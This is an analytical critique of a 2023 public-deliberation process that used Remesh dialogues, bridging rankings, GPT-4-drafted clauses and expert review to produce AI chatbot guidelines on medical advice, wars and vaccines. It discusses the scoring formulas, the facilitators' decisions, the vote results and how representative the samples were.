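Hafid and colleagues raise a related objection that applies even when the estimates are perfect. Under a max-min rule, a single very dissatisfied group can lower the quality of the result for everyone else. Suppose a segment with 11 percent of the population accepts an answer at 40 percent, and the rest accept it at 90. About 85 percent of people agree with this answer, but the max-min rule would prefer one that only half of every segment accepts. Hafid and colleagues therefore used the median group instead of the worst-off one to measure how well a list of answers serves different political groups. The max-min result may be right for a peace agreement, since a small party can restart a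 war, but it is harder to defend for rules on how a chatbot should talk about vaccines.

### The top of the ranking rewards luck

Choosing the highest scores from a long list also favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. An artificial example shows how strong this effect can be. All 273 answers have a true agreement of exactly 55 percent in each of ten segments, and each segment's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

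An average answer then gets an estimated score of about 47, because the lowest of ten noisy figures tends to be one with a large negative error. The ten highest-scoring answers average about 53 and stand out in the ranking, even though they are no better than the other 263. The effect would be smaller in an actual session, where answers differ in quality and errors aren't independent.

Random error in the model's estimates does the most harm when one group's support for an answer is low and the model overestimates it. If 40 percent of Republicans accept an answer but the model estimates 55 percent, a divisive idea enters the drafting stage as consensus and may survive until the final vote.

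### Whether bland answers win

A ranking by shared agreement may also favor vague answers. Few people would object to "Give accurate information," for example, but it doesn't settle disagreements about how an AI should behave. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that groups typically agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. They warn that methods based only on agreement may be biased toward abstract statements, and they want to combine these methods with an automated measure of how concrete a statement is.

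Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), including Konya, tested a version of this idea in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measured a statement's ambiguity by asking raters whether it permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. If *x* is the average verdict on a case, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when all raters agree, 0.64 when 24 of 30 agree, and 1 when they split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all cases. For the comparison with bridging, a language model wrote the cases and simulated the raters.

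The researchers applied the measure to four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They defined bridging as the lower of the two opinion groups' levels of agreement, which is the max-min rule with two segments. They had expected ambiguous statements to bridge better, but found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in any of the four. They suggest that vague statements may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

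They also looked at statements an AI system had written to help small groups in Britain find common ground on questions such as the minimum wage. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only a little. Because an agreement vote on Remesh is either yes or no, the max-min ranking would miss much of this loss of enthusiasm.

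These results weaken the claim that vagueness wins support, but bland answers remain a concern because a statement can be clear and still trivial, such as a rule that the AI should link to its sources. The measure is also uncertain. The researchers compared simulated scores with human ones only for 20 policies on campus speech, not for the Polis statements, and the rank correlation was a moderate 0.48.

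### Questions that have no shared answer

Sometimes no answer is acceptable to every group, and the rule then identifies only the least unpopular ones. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have to decide anyway. For example, it has to choose whether its assistant will tell users that a vaccine is safe.

Their wider 2023 paper explains why this is likely on the subjects where a shared answer would help most. On divisive issues, few answers have strong support in every segment, and perhaps nobody in a session of 300 people thinks of one. A collective dialogue can only rank what people have written, so it can't find a compromise that nobody wrote. Someone may also propose an idea that informed participants would accept, but that looks divisive because many in the session misunderstand the facts.

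The team suggests replacing the max-min rule with a count of approvals when a decision can't wait, or with some setting of the general formula. It also suggests using bridging only during the discussion, to show participants what they have in common, and ranking the possible clauses by approvals. Either way, the majority decides the contested questions, so the process loses what distinguished it from a poll.

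Hafid and colleagues studied rules that aim for a fair list of answers instead of one shared answer. One of them, justified representation, comes from the theory of committee elections. With 300 participants and a list of five answers, it requires that in any group of 60 people who all approve of the same answer, at least one approves of something on the list. A stricter version assigns every participant to one answer on the list, so that each answer represents about the same number of people.

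On the two divisive protest questions, rules of this kind left fewer people unrepresented than the max-min rule when the list was short, but the answers they chose had less agreement across political groups. No rule was best on every measure. A fair list describes a divided public better but is a worse starting point for guidelines, because it may contain both "steer clear of the topic" and "give the best sources for both sides", and someone still has to choose between them.

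### A second way for an answer to qualify

The team later changed the selection step to deal with the false veto. While preparing the 2024 dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, they worried that the max-min rule could drop a statement both sides accepted because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one demographic subgroup would reject it. Konya and colleagues therefore added a method modeled on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. X users write notes that add context to posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

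The method needs no demographic groups. It codes each vote as 1 for agree and −1 for disagree, and looks for numbers that make the following prediction as close as possible to the votes:

predicted vote = μ + *i*(*p*) + *i*(*s*) + *f*(*p*) × *f*(*s*)

- μ is the general tendency of all voters to agree with any statement.
- *i*(*p*) is the tendency of voter *p* to agree with any statement.
- *i*(*s*) is the agreement with statement *s* that doesn't depend on which side a voter is on.
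- *f*(*p*) and *f*(*s*) are the positions of the voter and the statement on the main line of division, so their product is positive when both are on the same side.

Suppose μ is 0.1 and two voters both have an *i*(*p*) of 0.2, but their positions are 0.6 and −0.6. For a statement with *i*(*s*) = 0.5 and a slant *f*(*s*) of 0.1, the predicted votes are 0.86 and 0.74, so both voters probably agree. For a statement with *i*(*s*) = 0.1 and a slant of 0.9, the predicted votes are 0.94 and −0.14. The first voter is predicted to agree more strongly with the second statement, but only the first statement is likely to get agreement from both.

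The method also corrects for people who agree with everything by capturing that tendency in *i*(*p*), so it no longer raises each statement's score. The early Remesh model had a similar term but included it when calculating an answer's percentage of agreement.

To select statements, the team measured how far each one lies from a target with zero slant and a side-independent agreement of 2:

distance = √(*f*(*s*)² + (*i*(*s*) − 2)²)

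Since votes run only from −1 to 1, a statement would normally fall well short of the target, and its distance depends mostly on *i*(*s*). A statement with *i*(*s*) = 0.6 and a slant of 0.1 is 1.40 from the target. One with *i*(*s*) = 0.7 but a slant of 0.8 ranks lower because its distance is 1.53.

A statement qualified if either its max-min agreement was above one threshold or its distance was below another. Adding the second test keeps statements that one bad estimate would have excluded, but it doesn't remove statements that pass because an estimate is wrong in their favor, and it may let a few more of them through. It also doesn't help with bland statements or with questions that have no shared answer. The peacebuilding project left little room for controlled experiments, so there is no measurement of how much the second test improved the selection.

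The new test also protects small groups less than the max-min rule does. It requires agreement across the main line of division, which is likely to run between a few large camps. If young people on both sides reject a statement that older people on both sides accept, the statement may show almost no slant and pass the new test, even though the max-min rule would have excluded it.

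## From shared answers to written rules

For each closing question, the ranking produced a short list of answers that every segment tended to accept. These answers mixed opinions, reasons and loose proposals, so the team had to turn them into clauses that an AI developer could use. Software produced a ranked list of 30 to 40 clauses, and people then decided which to keep and how to word them.

### How GPT-4 wrote the clauses

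The software handled one closing question at a time and sent GPT-4 two prompts for each. The first instructed it to summarize the ideas in the highest-ranked answers. The second instructed it to write a set of clauses and included the summary, two example clauses and the answers themselves, so an idea missing from the summary could still appear in the clauses.

One model clause required the AI to "maintain the highest epistemic standards" by giving accurate, well-sourced information that suits the context. The other required it to help users engage with political topics without persuading them of a particular view. Like nearly all the clauses in the final guidelines, both consist of a short title, a colon and an instruction.

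Language models tend to copy the content of examples as well as their form. The example clauses in the second prompt favor careful sourcing and neutrality, and so do the final guidelines. Participants also asked for these things, so the examples may have had little effect. Running the prompt with different examples, or with none, would show how much they mattered, but Konya and colleagues report no such test.

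Their paper gives the purpose of each prompt but not the wording. The code is in a repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for the ten grant projects. Even with the same code, a second run might produce different clauses, because GPT-4 can respond differently to the same prompt.

### How the justification score works

After GPT-4 wrote a clause, the software looked for the answer that best supported it. It did this partly by measuring semantic similarity, which converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists to estimate how close the texts are in meaning. Similarity alone can't separate support from contradiction, because opposite statements such as "The AI should give links" and "The AI should never give links" may score as very similar. The team therefore combined this measure with a GPT-4 prompt, which is better suited to making that distinction.

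Another GPT-4 prompt then judged entailment, meaning how strongly the answer implies the clause. The software converted the judgment into a number from 0 (not at all) to 1 (strongly) and multiplied it by the answer's bridging agreement, which is the agreement in the least favorable segment:

justification score = entailment × bridging agreement

If an answer fully implies a clause, consistent people who accept the answer should also accept the clause. Support for the clause should then be at least as high as support for the answer in every segment. For example, if 60 percent of the least favorable segment accepts the answer, at least 60 percent of every segment should accept the clause.

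That guarantee fails when an answer only partly implies a clause, and the multiplication then works as a rough discount. If an entailment of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance that the implication holds, the product would be the average guaranteed minimum, 48 percent (0.8 × 60 percent + 0.2 × 0). But the team treats entailment as a matter of degree, and a clause that mostly follows from an answer may still contain the one detail that people reject.

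### What one clause lost on the way

Konya and colleagues publish one worked example, from the vaccine run. GPT-4 wrote a clause about reputable sources, and the software matched it with a participant's answer. The table compares the two texts.

| | Participant's answer | GPT-4's clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When a user clearly intends to make a health decision | Always |
| Sources | Give priority to information from reputable medical sources | Link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies |
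| Professional advice | Stress the importance of consulting a professional | Not mentioned |

The entailment score was 0.8 and the answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

An entailment score of 0.8 seems too high. A rule for one situation doesn't imply the same rule for every situation. Someone who wants the AI to be careful when a health decision is at stake may want a short, direct answer when a student asks how vaccines work. The participant also didn't ask for links or peer-reviewed studies. Strictly speaking, the answer doesn't imply the clause at all, and 0.8 seems closer to a measure of how similar the two texts are.

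Leaving out the advice to consult a professional doesn't weaken the entailment, because a statement can imply one of its parts. But participants voted on the whole answer, and some may have agreed mainly because it recommended a professional. The 60 percent therefore doesn't show how many would have accepted the part about sources alone.

The score reflected some of the mismatch, since a clause that simply restated the answer would have scored 0.60. The facilitators also saw the answer beside the clause, so they could compare the two. The broader wording may not have reduced support in this case, though only the final vote could establish that. Under the final vaccine guidelines, the AI should include links to its sources and always suggest a medical professional, whatever the user's intent, and more than 90 percent of voters backed each rule.

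The formula has other weaknesses that this example doesn't show:

- A popular answer can make up for a loose connection. With an entailment of 0.6 and a bridging agreement of 80 percent, a clause scores 0.48. It ranks above a faithful restatement of an answer with 45 percent, which scores 0.45.
- Vague clauses have an advantage because specific statements imply general ones. Almost any answer implies that the AI should handle vaccine questions responsibly, so a clause to that effect could get an entailment close to 1.
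- The score uses only the best-matching answer. Ten supporting answers count for no more than one, and opposing answers don't lower the score. If one high-ranking answer asks for links and another asks the AI to avoid the subject, both can lead to high-scoring clauses that contradict each other.

GPT-4 also judged clauses it had written itself, and it may rate its own wording too highly. The team reports no comparison with human judgments, which a few people could have provided by rating 50 pairs of answers and clauses.

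### Choosing the first draft

The facilitators read the whole ranked list with the matching answers and kept 7 to 15 clauses. They dropped at least half of what GPT-4 had written and sometimes more than 80 percent. They looked for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well justified by the evidence.

These aims can conflict. GPT-4 wrote clauses separately for each closing question, so similar ideas could appear several times near the top of the list. Taking the ten highest-scoring clauses might have produced several rules about sources and none about emergencies. The facilitators had to decide, without a formula, when to choose a lower-scoring clause on a new subject over a higher-scoring clause on one already covered.

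Konya and colleagues call the resulting draft a strong reflection of informed public consensus because its clauses come from answers with high bridging agreement. This claim is reasonable for a clause that stays close to its answer, but weaker for the draft as a whole, because the same list of answers could have produced several different drafts. One might focus on giving information and another on sending people to professionals, and the same description would apply to both.

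### What the doctors added

At the demo day in September 2023, one attendee wondered why the experts came in only after the public had spoken. The attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), also record the idea of making the text representative first and then improving its quality, and the difficulty of balancing the two. If experts had written the first draft, they would have decided which subjects the public discussed. Because they joined later, the text started from the public's ideas, though the experts could still change it a great deal.

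The team documents one expert change in detail. A clause in the first medical draft told the AI to offer "potential options based on scientific research from trusted sources" but didn't define a trusted source. One of the doctors' comments proposed a ranking, and the team turned it into a new clause. It tells the AI to prefer sources in this order:

1. guidelines from medical societies, the professional associations of doctors
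2. meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies
3. single randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance
4. observational studies, which record what happens to patients without assigning treatments
5. doctors' opinions

This addition makes the guidelines clearer, because "trusted sources" could otherwise mean many things. But it isn't based on any participant's answer and has no justification score. In the final vote, 64 percent supported it, compared with 75 percent for the medical guidelines as a whole. Only one medical clause received less support.

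The vote doesn't show why people hesitated. The technical terms may have put some of them off. Others may have taken the ranking to mean that their own doctor was the least reliable source, even though another clause says the AI can't replace a consultation with a health professional. The vaccine guidelines repeat the ranking almost word for word but explain that the society guidelines are written by experts who have reviewed all the research. That version got 73 percent. The topic and the voters were also different, so the added explanation may not be why the results differed.

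The repetition also suggests that the facilitators carried an expert's suggestion from one topic to another.

Doctors know more than the public about how to rank evidence, but other questions are less clearly theirs to decide. In *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, the OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee gave the example of a user with a mental health problem. He said experts may know how to encourage such a person to see a therapist, but it isn't clear that they should decide whether the chatbot should do that or keep talking. Experts might want chatbots to help as much as possible because therapists are scarce, while the public might not want people to rely on chatbots. His team was therefore testing a process in which the public set the goals and experts drafted the behavior to meet them.

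The 2023 process didn't separate these roles. Experts could comment on any part of the text, on questions of fact or values. The clause the doctors criticized offered "potential options". In the final medical guidelines, what seems to be its successor tells the AI to give no diagnosis or treatment advice and to provide a range of scientific information with links. This may be a sensible limit, but it is a decision about how much help people should get. Konya and colleagues don't say whether experts, the public or the facilitators asked for it. The new clause had 63 percent support, the lowest of any clause in the three sets.

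The team also could not show that the expert stage improved the quality of the guidelines, as it was meant to. It measured support for the doctors' ranking, but not how much the ranking improved the guidelines. In its talk at OpenAI's demo day, the team named an objective measure of policy quality as a next step and remarked that it is hard to optimize something you can't measure.

### How the public's comments changed the text

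In the second dialogue, participants wrote comments on the text that the experts had helped revise. The facilitators then adjusted it, for example to address the concerns of people who did not support it.

This works well for objections to wording or to a missing exception, but it can't satisfy people who reject the whole approach. OpenAI reported that every session contained a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Satisfying this group would have meant removing restrictions that the majority wanted, so the group strongly disagreed with the outcome.

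In this dialogue, participants judged whole sections rather than single clauses. If a section has three clauses and people dislike one of them, the section's support figure won't show which. The written comments might, but the facilitators have to find the relevant ones and decide how many similar comments justify a change. After this revision, the public saw the text again only in the final vote, where people could accept or reject clauses but not amend them. The process also has no rule for removing a clause that does badly in that vote.

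### The citizens' statement

The citizens' statement gave voters a diverse selection of the most agreed-upon reasons for and against the guidelines. The team cites a 2018 Massachusetts citizens' review of a proposed law on patient safety and hospital transparency as the source of the idea. Panelists in such a review work out the arguments together, whereas the 2023 participants wrote their reasons separately and the facilitators chose among them.

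Choosing reasons by agreement can weaken the case against the guidelines. Suppose 80 percent of participants support them and 20 percent oppose them. An objection that only opponents share can't get more than 20 percent agreement. A milder worry, such as the rules becoming outdated, may get 60 percent because many supporters share it. The milder worry would then rank first, and voters might never read the argument that persuaded most opponents. The requirement for a diverse selection lets the facilitators correct this but doesn't oblige them to. A simple remedy would be to rank the reasons against the guidelines using only opponents' votes.

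### What the facilitators decided

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators make many decisions with significant effects, and that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the process's legitimacy. They give six examples of these decisions. The table adds how each one could distort the result and which later step might correct it.

| Decision | Possible distortion | Later check |
|---|---|---|
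| How to explain the issue | Dwelling on AI errors could lead people to favor refusals | None, since the same team writes the material for every session |
| Which questions to ask | Questions about risks produce rules about risks | Comments in the second dialogue |
| Which clauses enter the first draft | A divisive but important rule disappears | Comments in the second dialogue |
| Which experts to involve | Experts with similar views make the same edits | The second dialogue and the final vote |
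| Which edits to make after feedback | An awkward objection gets no response | The final vote, as a yes or no |
| Which reasons go into the citizens' statement | Voters see weak arguments against the guidelines | None |

The facilitators could have introduced bias without meaning to. They had designed the method and wanted to show that it could find broad agreement, so they had a reason to prefer clauses that few people would oppose. There is no sign that they chose clauses for this reason, but it would be hard to detect because the published record gives the final clauses and the support for each, but not the clauses the facilitators rejected or the source of each edit.

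This falls short of the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) standard for public deliberation. The Washington research institute argues that people must be able to trace the outcome clearly to what happened in the deliberation. The first draft from the 2023 process came close, because each clause on the list had an answer beside it. The link between clauses and answers weakened as experts and facilitators rewrote the text, and the final guidelines don't include it.

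### The proposed safeguards

The team suggests standardizing these decisions more, through careful automation or a detailed guide that facilitators must follow. It also calls for strong governance of the facilitation and extensive transparency.

Automating the choice of clauses would make decisions more consistent, but whoever wrote the software's instructions would still decide how to weigh diversity against the justification score. A written guide would also depend on its writers' judgment, though people could at least read and criticize it before a run starts.

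Transparency is easier because most of the material already exists. The team could publish the ranked list, marking the clauses it rejected and explaining why. Aviv Ovadya, who advised the project, proposed a format for such records at OpenAI's demo day. Process cards describe a method's inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria, while run reports describe what happened in a particular trial. OpenAI asked all ten teams for both. A run report that listed every expert edit and its author would answer many questions about where a clause came from.

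Letting the public make some of the facilitators' decisions would go further. In the 2024 talk, a family doctor pointed out a similar problem in another grant project, where whoever selected the example cases could bring their own biases. Kevin Feng, from that project's team, replied that a representative group could use Remesh or Polis to vote on which cases to include.

The same idea would work for clauses. If each vote took 15 seconds, a participant could vote on 40 clauses in 10 minutes. At the project's pay of $12 to $15 an hour, wages for 300 people would total $600 to $750. Direct votes would replace the justification score, which relies on predicted agreement and GPT-4's judgment of entailment. Facilitators would still have to combine the winning clauses into a coherent text, because people may vote for rules that contradict each other.

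### Whether participants trusted the mixture

OpenAI concluded from the project that combining AI with steps that don't use AI, such as the final vote and "expert curation" of the AI's clauses, kept the efficiency of AI while the public still saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate. The facilitators did the curating, though, and the outside experts only commented on the draft afterward.

In the closing polls, the share of participants who trusted the process rose from 69 percent in the first dialogues to 76 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third, as the text came closer to completion.

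But the poll doesn't isolate trust in the use of AI. Before answering, participants in the second dialogue on wars read that "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy", that experts had refined it, and that the team would revise it again after the session. This description of the process didn't mention GPT-4. The third dialogues included an account of how the team had developed the guidelines, but the published outline doesn't show whether that account mentioned GPT-4.

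OpenAI found that some participants in its grant program felt nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. People who didn't know that GPT-4 had drafted the clauses couldn't take it into account. The study didn't compare its process with one run entirely by people or one that left more to AI, so it can't show that the human steps preserved trust. Telling a random half of the voters about GPT-4's role before the poll would have tested this directly.

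## What the three sets of guidelines say and how the public voted

In the final sessions, people voted on 38 clauses: 11 on medical advice, 15 on wars and conflicts, and 12 on vaccines. Every clause had majority support, ranging from 63 to 95 percent.

### Medical advice

OpenAI's list includes a question about medical advice, and the medical guidelines answer it cautiously. The AI may share general information and first-aid tips, but it should leave diagnosis and treatment to professionals.

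The most popular clause, with 81 percent support, requires the AI to make clear that it isn't a qualified professional, can make mistakes, and can't replace a consultation. General advice on diet, exercise, stress and sleep got 80 percent, and first-aid suggestions for minor injuries and symptoms got 75 percent. In a mental health crisis, the AI should respond kindly and give current contact details for a helpline (76 percent). It shouldn't suggest that users are dying unless it is urging them to call emergency services (72 percent).

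Voters were less sure how far the AI should go in an emergency. Seventy-nine percent supported having it help a user call emergency services. After that call, 65 percent supported having it give instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR, even though the clause allows only instructions that public health authorities have approved in advance.

The least popular clause, with 63 percent support, bans the AI from giving diagnoses or treatment advice but lets it share research-based information. Because a single vote covered both parts, it is hard to tell why people opposed the clause. Some may have wanted the AI to recommend treatments, while others may have thought that even general information was too much.

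### Wars and conflicts

This set is the longest and has the highest overall support. Its most popular clause, with 94 percent support, protects the privacy of people caught up in a war, including their addresses, political beliefs and military service. Almost as many voters wanted the AI to refuse to produce fake news reports, evidence or statements by world leaders (91 percent) and to refuse help with weapons, explosives or killing (90 percent). Another clause bars the AI from making persuasive arguments for violence, even when a user asks for them on both sides of a conflict (88 percent).

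The clauses on information got somewhat less support. They require the AI to separate facts from speculation and tell users when sources conflict (86 percent), and to present several viewpoints without taking sides (84 percent). A rule to prefer news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press over social media and partisan sites got 78 percent, as did a rule to explain the relevant law, including the obligations of "the user's member state". The term "member state" is UN vocabulary and probably came from the UN personnel among the experts.

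Under the least popular clause, with 76 percent support, the AI should describe atrocities in general terms and not show graphic images. The next least popular, with 77 percent, instead forbids withholding any relevant information about historical conflicts.

### Vaccines

The vaccine guidelines mostly govern which sources the AI uses and how it presents them. The AI should always suggest consulting a medical professional (94 percent support), link to its sources (92 percent), and avoid advertisements, lay opinions and other material without peer review (89 percent). It should also say that it isn't human and can't reliably give personal medical advice. That clause seems to have the most support in the three sets, since Konya and colleagues report a maximum of 95 percent and no other clause got more than 94.

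Several clauses address the worries of one side or the other. They have the AI explain how vaccines that reach the public have met safety and efficacy standards (83 percent), answer questions about possible harms with objective data (86 percent), and believe medical journals over drug companies when the two contradict each other (77 percent). People who trust vaccines and people who distrust their makers could both find something they wanted, which may help explain the support across parties.

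The least popular clause, with 64 percent support, says that when there is no medical consensus, the AI should offer evidence from several sources without claiming a definitive answer. In the first vaccine dialogue, the same question had produced incompatible answers with identical support. The final wording doesn't establish who decides whether a consensus exists, which is the hardest part of the question. Medical bodies consider it settled that vaccines don't cause autism, but many people who ask about it aren't convinced. An assistant could give them a plain no or a survey of opinions, depending on whose view of the consensus its developer adopts.

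### The same rule in three votes

All three sets open with a clause saying that the guidelines are provisional and should be updated as new issues arise and AI changes. The clause got 74 percent support for medical advice, 92 percent for wars and 88 percent for vaccines. OpenAI highlighted it as a popular idea that emerged across different groups of participants, with average support of 85 percent. It is easy to accept because it doesn't tell the AI to do anything, and skeptics can support it as a promise that the rules may change.

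The low medical figure is part of a pattern in which several rules got 9 to 18 points less support from the medical voters than from the others. The ranking of medical sources got 9 points less support in the medical run than in the vaccine run. The reminder that the AI is no substitute for a doctor got 81 percent in the medical run and about 95 percent in the vaccine run.

The wording and the voters varied a little between topics, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a consistent gap. Medical voters may have been warier of the subject, or the facilitators may have asked the question differently in their first run. Konya and colleagues don't discuss the gap. Without an explanation, a clause with 75 percent support in the medical set may be just as acceptable to the public as one with 88 percent in the vaccine set.

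### Support across parties and other groups

The table gives the percentage in favor of each set as a whole.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 75 | 81 | 78 |
| Democrats | 78 | 85 | 87 |
| Independents | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Republicans | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Bridging support | 70 | 75 | 72 |
| Least supportive segment | Women, Black participants, non-religious people, and people with a high school education or less | Religious people who aren't Christian | Republicans |

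Some voters who didn't support a set of guidelines were unsure about it. The paper's breakdown of the medical vote implies that about 12 percent opposed the guidelines and 13 percent were unsure.

Democrats and Republicans were 15 points apart in their support for the guidelines on vaccines, the team's stress test, compared with 4 points on medical advice and 8 on wars. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans still backed the vaccine text. This is good evidence that people of all parties can accept the same rules on sources and disclaimers. It is weaker evidence that they agree on the disputed facts, because the guidelines leave most of those to the AI and its sources.

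Support for the medical advice guidelines varied less by party than by gender and education. It was 80 percent among men and 70 percent among women, and 81 percent among people with a college degree compared with 70 percent among those who had not gone beyond high school.

In the results table from the first vaccine dialogue, participants under 34 and non-religious participants were usually the least favorable groups. In the final vote, support was 83 percent among those aged 18 to 24, 80 percent among those aged 25 to 34, and 81 percent among the non-religious, all above the overall figure. The votes were on different texts, and the revisions may have won these groups over. But large errors in the early estimates for each group could also explain the reversal.

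OpenAI reported that all the guidelines had over 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The lowest figure was exactly 72 percent, and these percentages are for each set as a whole. Six individual clauses had less than 72 percent support among all voters, and the paper doesn't break down clause votes by party. A clause with 64 percent support overall could have lacked a majority in one party. For example, if Republicans made up 28 percent of voters and 45 percent of them accepted the clause, 71 percent support among everyone else would bring the total to 64 percent.

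Bridging support also depends on how the team drew the segments. It required at least 100 people in each, so it put Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and other non-Christian participants into one segment of roughly 120 people. Support for the war guidelines was lowest in that segment, at 75 percent. Muslims were about 1 percent of the sample, or about ten people. If they had all voted no, readers couldn't have told from the published figures, even though conflicts in majority-Muslim countries are among the most likely subjects of the guidelines.

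### A parent asks about a feverish child

Suppose a parent asks how much of a common over-the-counter medicine to give a four-year-old with a fever. Five of the medical clauses could apply.

| What the clause requires | How it applies to the request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at once about danger to life if a situation might be an emergency | Applies if a fever counts as a possible emergency | 67% |
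| Give no diagnosis or treatment advice in response to general medical questions | Seems to rule out giving a dose | 63% |
| Offer basic first-aid suggestions for minor symptoms | May allow a dose, if giving medicine counts as first aid | 75% |
| Rank sources, from medical society guidelines down to doctors' opinions | Leaves out the package label, the obvious place to look up a dose | 64% |
| Explain that the AI isn't a doctor | Adds a warning to any reply | 81% |

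Three assistants could answer the parent differently, and the developers of each could claim to follow the guidelines. One might refuse to discuss the dose and tell the parent to call a doctor. Another might link to a medical society's dosing chart. A third might state the dose for the child's weight, with a warning.

A lawyer might reconcile the clauses by treating the ban on treatment advice as the general rule and the permission for first aid as an exception, but it would still be unclear what first aid covers. To many people it means bandages and cold compresses, so the AI might suggest rest and drinks but withhold the dose. No clause determines which rule takes priority when two apply. The vote doesn't either, since the process has no rule favoring the more popular clause.

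The choice matters because a wrong dose can harm a child, and a parent who is refused an answer may turn to a worse source. Someone at the AI company would have to make this choice while training the model, without guidance from the public. Two people who voted for the medical guidelines may have expected opposite replies to this parent.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that rules a developer can apply directly need tighter language than their process produces, with clear definitions and careful handling of edge cases and loopholes. The expert stage should have caught some of these problems, but the conflict over treatment advice remained.

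The war guidelines have a similar gap. A student might ask how guerrillas in a past war ambushed convoys. One clause forbids withholding relevant information about historical conflicts. Another requires the AI to refuse to give information on combat tactics that someone could use to hurt people, which covers almost any tactic.

To address this, the team suggests adapting the facilitation to the setting where a developer will use the rules, and perhaps adding dialogues on definitions and edge cases. At the project's recruitment cost of about $6 a person, a 300-person session would cost around $1,800. Participants could vote on replies to 20 requests like the parent's, and facilitators could then reword any clause that people interpreted differently. The team also proposes a measure of ambiguity, which Dong, Konya and others later developed.

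### Support rose after people voted on the clauses

In the third dialogues, Konya and colleagues asked participants whether they supported a policy before and after they evaluated its clauses one by one. The share in favor rose every time. The researchers modeled this loosely on deliberative polls, which ask people the same questions before and after they discuss an issue. They took the increase as basic evidence that taking part in the dialogue changed people's views.

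Reading each clause closely may have removed unfounded worries, but there are other explanations. Someone who has just approved nine clauses out of eleven may feel inconsistent rejecting the whole. People may also change an answer just because the moderator asks again. There was no control group that answered twice without voting on the clauses. According to the session outline, participants didn't exchange views between the two questions, so any real change of mind came from their own reading.

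The order of questions also affects the main results. In the outline, participants vote on the whole set after voting on its clauses, so the published figures of 75 to 81 percent are presumably the later, higher ones, from people who had considered every rule. Many voters in a referendum would have seen only a summary, so their support might be closer to the earlier figures.

Confidence in the public's insight had also risen during the first two dialogues, again without a control group. OpenAI reports that people also had more confidence in the public's ability after a session of Deliberation at Scale, another project in the grant program. Because that project used a different format, the rise is less likely to be caused by something specific to Remesh. People could still have a general tendency to speak well of the public after being asked to represent it.

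### What participants thought of the process

At the end of every dialogue, participants rated their agreement with three statements. Across all sessions, 87 percent tended to agree that the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, 79 percent that the team would use their contributions appropriately, and 75 percent that they would trust the process to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus. These combined figures appear to weight the three types of session equally, although the last type had more than three times as many participants as either of the others. Weighting by the number of recruits would raise the figure for trust in the process to about 79 percent.

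The wording made it easy to agree. A participant could agree with "enjoyable or meaningful" after a dull session on an important subject, or after an entertaining one that seemed pointless. All three statements were positive, so a tendency to agree regardless of content would have raised every score.

Just before the statements, participants read a message that thanked them and described the larger project as a way to create AI policy that "reflects the informed consensus of the public". The statement about trust then used nearly the same words. The team reasonably wanted people to understand how their session fitted into the larger project, but the message presented the project's aim as if it were already a feature of the process. Participants might have reported less trust if the description had been neutral or had also mentioned the facilitators' control over the text.

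The belief that contributions would be used appropriately also meant something different in each session. Participants in the first two dialogues had written answers and comments that could still change the text. Those in the last dialogue voted on a finished version, so for them appropriate use mainly meant counting their votes honestly. That may be why agreement was highest there, at 82 percent, compared with 78 and 77 percent in the earlier sessions.

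### The comparison with human rights

The team also wanted a check that didn't depend on popularity, since a majority can support a rule that violates someone's rights. It had GPT-4 compare each of the 38 guideline clauses with each of the 30 articles in the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1,140 pairs in all.

GPT-4 found no conflicts between the guidelines and the Declaration. It labeled 13 percent of the guideline-article pairs consistent for medical advice, 15 percent for vaccines and 27 percent for wars, and the rest neutral. The percentages are low because most of the articles, such as those on the right to marry or to have a nationality, have nothing to do with chatbots. The war guidelines probably scored higher because they deal with privacy, personal safety, food and shelter, which the Declaration also covers.

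The absence of conflicts is harder to interpret. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the right to seek, receive and impart information, but several clauses restrict information by having the AI withhold graphic images, some facts about combat and any persuasive case for violence. GPT-4 apparently labeled every pairing of these clauses with Article 19 neutral or consistent. A human rights lawyer might find all of these limits justified, since the Declaration allows restrictions that protect other people's rights, but would probably expect an argument for them.

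Konya and colleagues report no human check of these labels. They could have asked lawyers to judge a sample and tested whether GPT-4 flags made-up clauses that plainly violate the Declaration, such as an instruction to report users' religion to the police. Without such a test, zero conflicts could mean that the guidelines respect human rights or that GPT-4 rarely labels anything a conflict.

The team also suggests using a similar tool to check whether a policy is internally consistent. The 11 medical clauses form only 55 pairs, so a person could also check them by hand. One pair consists of the ban on treatment advice and the permission to suggest first aid.

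## How far the support figures can be trusted

The overall support figures of 75 to 81 percent come from people who take paid online studies through Prolific. They represent the opinion of the American public only if these people resemble the rest of the country and the votes measured what they seem to measure.

### How the samples differed from the country

The team balanced its samples against census figures, and the shares of men, women, Democrats and Republicans were within five percentage points of the national shares. Other characteristics were much further off. The table covers the final votes and gives a range where the three samples differed.

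| | US benchmark | Final-vote samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19% | 7% |
| White | 58% | 66–67% |
| Protestant | 46% | 31–32% |
| Not religious | 24% | 39–41% |
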